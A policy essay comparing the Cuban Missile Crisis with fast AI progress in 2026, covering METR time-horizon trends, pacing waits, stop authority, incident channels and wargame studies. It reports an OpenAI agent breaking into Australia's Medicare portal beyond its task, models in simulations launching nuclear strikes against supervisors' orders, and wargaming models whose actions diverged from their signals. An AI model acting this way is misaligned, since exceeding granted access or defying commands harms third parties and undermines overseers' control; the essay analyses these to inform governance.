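*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that developers increase the computing power in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold each year, and that better algorithms triple what each unit of that computing power can achieve. Together these give more than a tenfold improvement a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls at about the same rate. Developers also add roughly 2.5 times as much computing power each year for running models. Combined with the tenfold fall in running costs, this means they could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent.

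The rapid growth of AI research effort matters little while AI does a small part of the research. But suppose AI comes to contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. Over the next year, human effort would grow by about 4% and AI effort would grow 25-fold, making the total about 13 times larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten years.

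Thirteen times the effort may not produce thirteen times the results, because experiments take time and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for fields such as particle physics and drug development, but expect mathematics and computer science to progress much faster. METR also estimated the speed-up at Anthropic to be about twofold, far less than tenfold.

The decisions they have in mind include how to control new weapons of mass destruction, how to stop someone using AI to set up a dictatorship, and whether digital beings deserve moral consideration. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse. They would come close together because the technologies behind them would arrive close together.

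### The crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what this might do to decision-making by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in a single decade. In their scenario, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy's belief that a decision within 24 hours in the actual crisis would have been riskier.

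The 31 hours is thirteen days divided by ten, but the 20 minutes, which would correspond to 200 minutes in 1962, looks too short. Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's demand about Turkey at about ten in the morning, Washington time, and Kennedy released his reply that evening. At ten times the speed, he would have had closer to an hour to reply, and about ten hours to move from favoring an air strike to choosing a blockade.

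MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology can speed up while people do not. If people sped up along with everything else, the acceleration wouldn't matter, because the same events would just happen faster. In a second version of their thought experiment, technology advances at its historical rate, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The delays of October 1962 would do more damage in a crisis compressed into 31 hours. The Navy's "emergency" messages were arriving four hours late, which would be as bad in the shorter crisis as a 40-hour delay would have been in 1962. Khrushchev's first letter took about 12 hours to reach the White House, more than a third of the compressed crisis. Faster communications would fix both problems, but they wouldn't help people change their minds faster, and McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president needed several meetings and several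 nights to change theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but they expect human brains and the schedules of institutions to remain the limit.

They give Arkhipov "less than an hour" to talk his captain out of firing B-59's nuclear torpedo, which is much too generous. With events moving ten times faster, that would correspond to as much as ten hours in 1962, but the Americans had been dropping explosives around the submarine for only about four. The exchange on the tower that Ketov described can hardly have taken more than a few minutes, and a tenth of that would be seconds.

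B-59 is also an odd example for their argument, because conversations would not speed up in the faster decade, and Arkhipov would still have had his few minutes. But the officials who designed the signals would have had less time to consider how a frightened crew might interpret them, and crews would have faced such moments more often.

### What thirteen days of AI progress amounts to

METR mainly measures AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

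A doubling time makes it possible to work out how much changes while leaders deliberate. A period of 3.6 months is about 109.5 days, so over *t* days the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/109.5:

- 13 days, the length of the missile crisis: 2^(13/109.5) ≈ 1.09, or growth of about 9 percent
- 60 days: 2^(60/109.5) ≈ 1.46, or about 46 percent
- 90 days: 2^(90/109.5) ≈ 1.77, or about 77 percent

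Some proposals for pacing AI development involve waits of 60 to 90 days. Over a full year the growth is about tenfold.

The situation in Cuba changed more in thirteen days than AI usually does now. On 16 October few if any of the Soviet launchers were ready to fire, and by the 27th all 24 were. If a leader spent thirteen days arguing about an AI system, the technology would usually be much the same at the end, though it would not be after 90 days.

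The calculation treats growth as smooth, but growth comes in jumps when developers release new models. Over thirteen days, there might be no change or a jump much bigger than 9 percent. The trend also covers only public models, and developers have stronger ones they have not released.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 9 percent longer time horizon therefore does not mean 9 percent more ability, let alone 9 percent more danger.

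The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the same is true of the 3.6-month estimate, growth over 90 days would be between 68 and 88 percent. The time horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Leaders therefore have a better idea of how fast AI is improving than of what it can do today.

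### One crisis or a long series?

A year contains 28 periods as long as the thirteen-day crisis. If the trend continues, AI would be a little more capable at the start of each period than at the start of the one before, and no single period would stand out. A company might decide to release a model in one period and to let its agents run more of its research in another. Each decision could look small and still commit the company to the next.

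MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a series of decisions in rapid succession. The October 1962 crisis was short, which affected almost everything Kennedy did. He and his advisers could drop most other work while it lasted, but nobody could keep up daily ExComm meetings for two years.

The one advantage of a series of crises over a single crisis is that people can learn from early mistakes while they are still small. How much this helps depends on how quickly the crises come. MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions usually learn by trial and error over something like a human lifetime, which would be far too slow.

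An acute crisis could still arise during AI development, as the missile crisis did during a longer series of confrontations that included the Bay of Pigs and the disputes over Berlin. A developer might discover that an agent had done something dangerous, or one government might conclude that another was about to gain a decisive lead. Leaders might then have days to respond, and the situation would be much closer to that of 1962.

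### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), but could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

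One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may overstate the danger. The Navy's first boarding in 1962 passed without incident, but that ship was unlikely to cause trouble. In 2026 the military picked the ship because of its supposed cargo, so its crew or government might have had more reason to resist. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond when asked about the incident.

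The episode resembles the false alarms of October 1962, when people close to events stopped a mistake by checking it. There was only just enough time, because the aircraft had already taken off. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that politicians and the technology industry are preoccupied with AI that escapes human control, whereas this incident happened "under direct human supervision". The complaint is fair, though Biddle overstates the danger in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction. The ship incident, which involved two nuclear powers, is probably the closest parallel to 1962 that AI has produced so far. It happened because officials believed a report, and it did not require an unusually capable AI system.

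### A breach that took three months to reach the prime minister's office

In June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew what and when:

- 19 June: An internal OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
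- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm that the weakness is real.
- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office has been told.
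- 23 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

The agent did not reach individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

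Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba two days after a plane photographed them. Albanese's office learned about the agent after 92 days, about seven times as long as the whole missile crisis. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by about 79 percent in that time. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days, but the Australian side was slow too. The email went unnoticed for 36 hours, which is longer than the whole crisis lasts in MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment.

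The delay mattered little because the agent did little harm. But Kennedy could spend six days choosing a response only because he knew early that he needed one. The incident is more like Maultsby's flight over Siberia, which the White House heard about when it was nearly over.

### Comparing the two, point by point

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and the attempts to control them. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. They add that its progress is fast and uncertain, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that the comparison can help even where the two differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and we also learn something by finding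 that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The missile crisis is most useful in this last way, because each difference shows which of Kennedy's methods depended on conditions that leaders dealing with AI may not have.

| | October 1962 | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Photographs that analysts understood within a day | Gradual signs that experts read differently |
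| Who has to agree | Two governments, which left Castro out | Several companies and several governments |
| What is known about the danger | The type of missile and its range, but not where the warheads were | Abilities that testers can measure only roughly |
| Who is on the other side | Khrushchev, who could bargain | Rivals who can bargain, and possibly an AI system that cannot |
| Who can stop it | Two leaders with imperfect control of their forces | Each company for its own systems, and nobody for all of them |
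| What thirteen days of waiting changes | All 24 launchers become ready | Time horizons grow by about 9 percent |

On 16 October, nobody at the White House disputed that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, but informed people can disagree about whether the moment to act on AI has come. A leader who wants to wait can use that disagreement as a reason. Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. In a filing in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading the METR assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not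 see the unredacted version.

Developers and governments have more warning about AI than Kennedy had about the missiles, because the signs are gradual. They can see the trend and prepare for it if they choose to.

The uncertainty about AI is also harder to remove. Kennedy mostly lacked information about things he couldn't see, and a photograph or a spy could have supplied some of it. METR had access inside Anthropic and was still unsure, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have even less evidence to judge from.

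Competition makes it harder to wait. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and an argument by Toby Ord that the leading AI project would have little time for safety research because its rivals would be so close behind. A developer in that position is more like one of the governments of July 1914 than like Kennedy, who could safely wait a day. The comparison is not exact, because a company that falls a few weeks behind can catch up, unlike many defeated armies.

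Kennedy's settlement also depended on Khrushchev, who wanted to survive, could use a day's delay to turn his ships around, and could accept a private promise. Rival companies and governments have similar reasons to bargain, but more of them would have to agree, and it would be much harder to arrange a promise as secret as Kennedy's, which only nine men knew about. A badly behaved AI agent poses a different problem. The one in Australia was not a party to any dispute, and OpenAI could have stopped it if anyone had been watching. A much more capable system might be able to discuss terms. But Kennedy could check Khrushchev's promise by photographing the missiles on their way home, and it is unclear how anyone could check an AI's.

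Even when there is a counterpart to bargain with, someone must have the power to make the decision. Kennedy could rule out an attack on 27 October against the advice of his generals, and Khrushchev could order the missiles home. An AI company's chief executive can halt the company's own project, but competitors can carry on. An American president has more power over American companies but none over Chinese ones. The Straits Times reported that, in September 2026, President Donald Trump and some of his key allies opposed drastic curbs on AI development.

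## Which practices could serve leaders facing fast AI developments

Nobody can halt AI development everywhere, but the heads of companies and governments still decide how to make the choices they control. Some practices that leaders and officers used in 1962 could help, and by late 2026 AI companies and governments had begun to build their own versions.

### Reversible first steps and agreed waits

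In 1962 Kennedy gave Soviet captains 39 hours to turn around before the US Navy began enforcing its blockade. An AI developer could similarly wait after finishing a model before giving it important work, and shorten or extend the wait as test results come in.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026) quotes the key passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors without any human understanding of the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down.

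Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend.

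Two analyses, one by Lifland and one by Gould and Bostock (2026), estimate how much later major milestones would arrive. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock's paper, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, uses that group's model, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.

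| Wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay can still exceed a single wait, since each new generation brings another. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers what he calls an optimistic case, in which six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. He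 finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. In September Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

Even a short wait can help if people learn something during it. On the night of 22 October 1962, a three-hour wait was enough for the Presidium to learn that Kennedy had chosen a blockade. A 14-day wait would help if testers spent it looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI model, and if someone had already decided what would happen when they found it. Kennedy's administration began the blockade without settling how it would get rid of the missiles already in Cuba, and a waiting period could similarly begin without a plan for acting on what testers find. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over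 such decisions because the science of assessing AI risk is still weak.

The rules also need to define when the wait starts. In the LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code identifying one exact version of a model. Nobody inside the company could then use that version, except for safety tests, for a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter a harmful model already doing damage, and a higher body would later confirm or cancel the decision.

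David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but firms making small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a reasonable objection to compulsory audits if the law covers small models. It is much weaker against a waiting period, which would apply only to models well ahead of earlier ones and would burden the leading company most. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's warning deserves attention but should not become an excuse to entrench American labs.

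*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm it might have to pay for, such as a breach of a government website. It works less well against a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns.

Competition is probably the harder problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities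 by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. A company acting alone can therefore sacrifice a lot commercially for very little delay, though Anthropic may still get the better security it wanted.

### A team that plans for a halt

In 1962 one group of Kennedy's advisers wrote a plan for a blockade and another wrote a plan for an air strike, then the groups criticised each other's work. Before an AI emergency, a company or government could ask one team for the best plan to continue and another for the best plan to stop.

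Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how anyone would carry it out. He warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms in advance, politicians will reach for a flawed version later. There are at least five distinct proposals to start from:

- Waiting periods of the kind Amodei recommends.
- A cap on the computing power companies spend on AI research, which Lifland's group prefers.
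- A ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.
- A shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November.
- A pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, which Lifland considers the best course.

Lifland's proposal includes a fallback in case the talks fail and China seems determined to race. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. In 1962, no ExComm working group planned what to do if the first step toward a negotiated settlement failed.

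A team assigned to make the case for a halt needs members who believe in it. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. These employees would probably write a better plan than a colleague assigned to play devil's advocate. The team also needs as much of the leader's time as the rival team gets. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers spent far less time on the air strike plan than on the blockade.

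Such a plan could be useful even if a company that stopped permanently on its own might only hand the lead to its competitors, because the company could still use the plan to pause one training run or withdraw one model. To write it, a leader would also have to name the evidence that would justify using it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and a halt team could ask him what finding would convince him.

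The evidence from 1962 that rival teams improve decisions is mixed. Criticism improved the blockade plan, but Kennedy was probably leaning towards a blockade before the two teams met. There is no comparable record yet of rival teams changing a major decision at an AI company.

### Checking good news as well as bad

On 27 October 1962, Kennedy asked for proof that a missing U-2 had not simply crashed before he decided how to respond. In 2026, officials did much the same when they rechecked the evidence about a Chinese ship and called off the boarding in time.

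People have less reason to question a report that lets them carry on as planned. In 1962, Soviet officers warned that palm trees would not hide the missiles in Cuba, but their warning apparently never reached Khrushchev. At an AI company, a report that a new model is safe may likewise get less scrutiny when delaying the model would cost money.

Amodei wants every frontier developer to accept outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. He also wants compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

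Evaluators of an AI system need to be independent of its developer in the evidence they use as well as in who employs them. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator misses a dangerous flaw one time in five. If a second evaluator is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, the chance that both miss it is one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If both rely on the same tests designed by the developer, that chance could stay close to one in five.

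The main difficulty is the lack of a decisive test. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are examining the internal workings of models to understand them, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

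An outside check can catch errors that a company has missed or would rather not find. Leaders should give less weight to a reassuring result, because it may only mean that the tests were poor.

### Someone with the power to stop

At Volk Field in 1962, someone drove a car onto the runway and stopped nuclear-armed fighters from taking off on a false alarm. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should similarly always be able to stop an advanced AI model in the middle of a task. In his view, companies should treat such a model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.

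The person with the authority to stop an AI system has to know what the system is doing. OpenAI had the power to stop the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but nobody was watching it. The person also has to be able to make an honest mistake without being punished. An employee who expects trouble for interrupting valuable work will hesitate when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be.

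People close to events should have the power to stop an action, but not to start or escalate one. Garbuz and Grechko were also close to events on 27 October, and they ordered the shooting down of an American plane. A company could let a junior engineer halt an agent but require someone more senior to restart it or give it wider access. An unnecessary stop would delay ordinary work by a few hours. It could do harm if the agent were defending a hospital's network against an attack, so the company would need a backup for jobs like that.

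Telling an AI model to stop may not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated settings and found that models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A simulation is limited evidence about real systems, but it supports controls that work even if a model disobeys, such as cutting off its access to computers and passwords. Moscow had no such control over its tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba and had to rely on its troops there to obey orders.

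One person can't watch thousands of agents that act faster than anyone can read. Companies will need software to watch most of them, and that software may miss things or raise so many alarms that people stop paying attention. A human with a stop button is most useful for the few actions that could do serious damage, and companies can make agents wait for approval before taking them.

### A way to explain an accident

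In 1962 Washington had no direct line to tell Moscow that the U-2 over Siberia had strayed off course and was not looking for targets. Today, a government might need such a line to explain that an AI agent had broken into another country's systems by mistake.

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, and the two sides proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal had become an agreement by the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue, with the next round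 due by November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements, which use different names for the technology. The White House promises a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council writes "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Kennedy and Khrushchev left "offensive" weapons undefined and spent much of November 1962 arguing about bombers, so officials would do well to agree on examples of incidents before they need the channel.

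The agreement does not require either country to slow down. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that a truce was never likely, since Trump believes "whoever wins AI, wins". The race makes an accident channel more useful, because rivals have more reason to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz suggest a similar approach for military AI. They think formal arms control may be premature and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

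Mistrust is the obvious obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition and accusations of AI theft, but cites experts who see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. A government could also use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. In 1962, a faster line would only have delivered Dobrynin's false assurance about the missiles sooner. An explanation will be more convincing if it comes with evidence the other side can check, such as records of what the agent did.

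*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. Regular contact would let officials learn who their counterparts are and how they normally behave. Kennedy's advisers had no such routine with the Kremlin, and they misread Khrushchev's second letter as the work of a committee.

The channel also depends on companies, which will usually know about an accident before their governments do. Developers could give each other and their governments a named contact who answers day and night, so that warnings don't go unread the way OpenAI's email about Medicare did. Anthropic handled a different kind of warning more promptly. According to VandeHei and Allen, it disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs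 an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

### Terms a rival can accept

Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles in 1962 because he could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba and would get the American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. A deal to slow AI development would also have to give leaders on each side a gain they could present to their colleagues.

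Amodei's policy towards China offers Beijing little. He supports coordination on safety, but wants Washington to keep its export controls and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. There may be good strategic reasons for that position, but Beijing could easily see it as a request to slow down and accept second place. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious. This offers China more, but Washington would have to take a risk before knowing how China will respond.

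A third party can make a concession easier, as U Thant did for Khrushchev. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Governments could sign such a pact without admitting weakness, but a principle that everyone can accept may not require anyone to act differently.

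Agreement should be easier to reach among American companies, because Congress could bind all of them at once. No chief executive would have to explain to investors why the company had chosen to fall behind. Amodei says only a law can ensure that everyone complies. In the eleven weeks after his first call in September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress passed no new law.

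A rival may accept generous terms and then cheat. Kennedy could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba, but a secret research programme running on ordinary computers is much harder to detect. Until inspectors have better tools, a deal will probably have to cover things that outsiders can count, such as large data centres.

### AI models as advisers

Leaders will probably ask AI models for advice in a future crisis, and may already be asking them for advice now. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three models behave under pressure. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 in total.

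On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice for that turn before choosing. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

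At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table shows how often each model went further, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

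By this count, each model took part 14 times, so the percentages imply that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of 42 cases, or about three quarters. Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme move.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly, although eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Advisers who behaved like these models in October 1962 might have argued well about air strikes but never suggested removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

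The models also differed in their behavior. Claude did what it had announced in 84 percent of low-stakes moves, which built trust, but it often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 percent of its games without a deadline to all of them with one. It lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent when there was.

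These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without. The models played leaders in games that always produced a winner and put no lives at stake, so they may have played to win in a way they would not if they were advising a president. Developers have since released much stronger models. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

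Other experiments had broadly similar results. Payne describes a study by Lamparth and colleagues that put models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to small changes in how the researchers framed the scenario. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

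Leaders can still consult AI, which could list options in minutes or find the weak point in a plan that a tired group has stopped questioning. But they should ask directly for the best case for a concession, since the answer may not include one otherwise. They should also ask the same question with and without the deadline. If the advice changes completely, the deadline may be affecting the advice more than the facts are.

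### Practices that transfer badly

Kennedy gained a week to think by keeping the crisis secret within a small circle. An AI company would find this harder, since hundreds or thousands of employees know about its models and some already talk to reporters. Secrecy would also exclude independent experts who might correct a mistake. A company has good reason to hide the details of its models from thieves, but much less reason to hide an accident from a government whose systems the accident affected.

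Relying on one cautious leader is riskier with AI than it was in the missile crisis. Kennedy had to hold out against most of his advisers on 27 October, but AI leaders face many decisions over several years, and a board can replace a careful chief executive with a bolder one. Even a leader who stays has competitors who may be less careful. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible depends on his judgement and on his keeping his job, which is one reason to prefer rules that also bind his successors.

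The most dangerous part of the American approach in 1962 was the threat of attack, which raised the risk for everyone. Leaders may be tempted to copy it because Khrushchev backed down, but the United States also offered him concessions. One proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have governments sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Fujimoto and Benz compare it to nuclear deterrence. But the Soviet missiles were easy to recognise, while a bid for AI dominance might look much like ordinary research. A government could attack by mistake, and the victim would have to decide quickly how to respond. In Payne's games, threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance.

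### Rating the practices

The ratings are judgements, and the two columns measure different things. There may be clear evidence that a practice helped in 1962, even though the conditions that made it work are missing in AI.

| Practice | Strength of the 1962 evidence | Closeness of fit to AI | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible first steps and agreed waits | Moderate | Moderate | Delay gave both leaders time to think, but AI research continues during a wait |
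| Rival teams, one planning a halt | Moderate | Close | Any organisation can do it, though Kennedy was already leaning towards one plan |
| Independent checking | Strong | Moderate | Unchecked beliefs misled both sides, but nobody has a decisive test for a dangerous model |
| A named person who can stop a system | Strong | Close for one agent, weak for thousands | Individuals stopped false alarms, but people cannot follow every agent |
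| Channels to explain an accident | Strong on the need, weak on the remedy | Close | Slow messages added to the danger, but the hotline opened only afterwards |
| Terms a rival can accept | Moderate | Close between companies, weak between governments | Concessions eased the settlement, but an AI deal is harder to verify |
| Secrecy within a small circle | Moderate | Weak | It protected the first week's debate, but AI needs outside checks |
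| Reliance on one cautious leader | Moderate | Weak | Kennedy resisted pressure to attack, but AI involves many leaders over years |
| Threats that raise shared risk | Weak | Weak | Nobody can separate their effect from that of the concessions |
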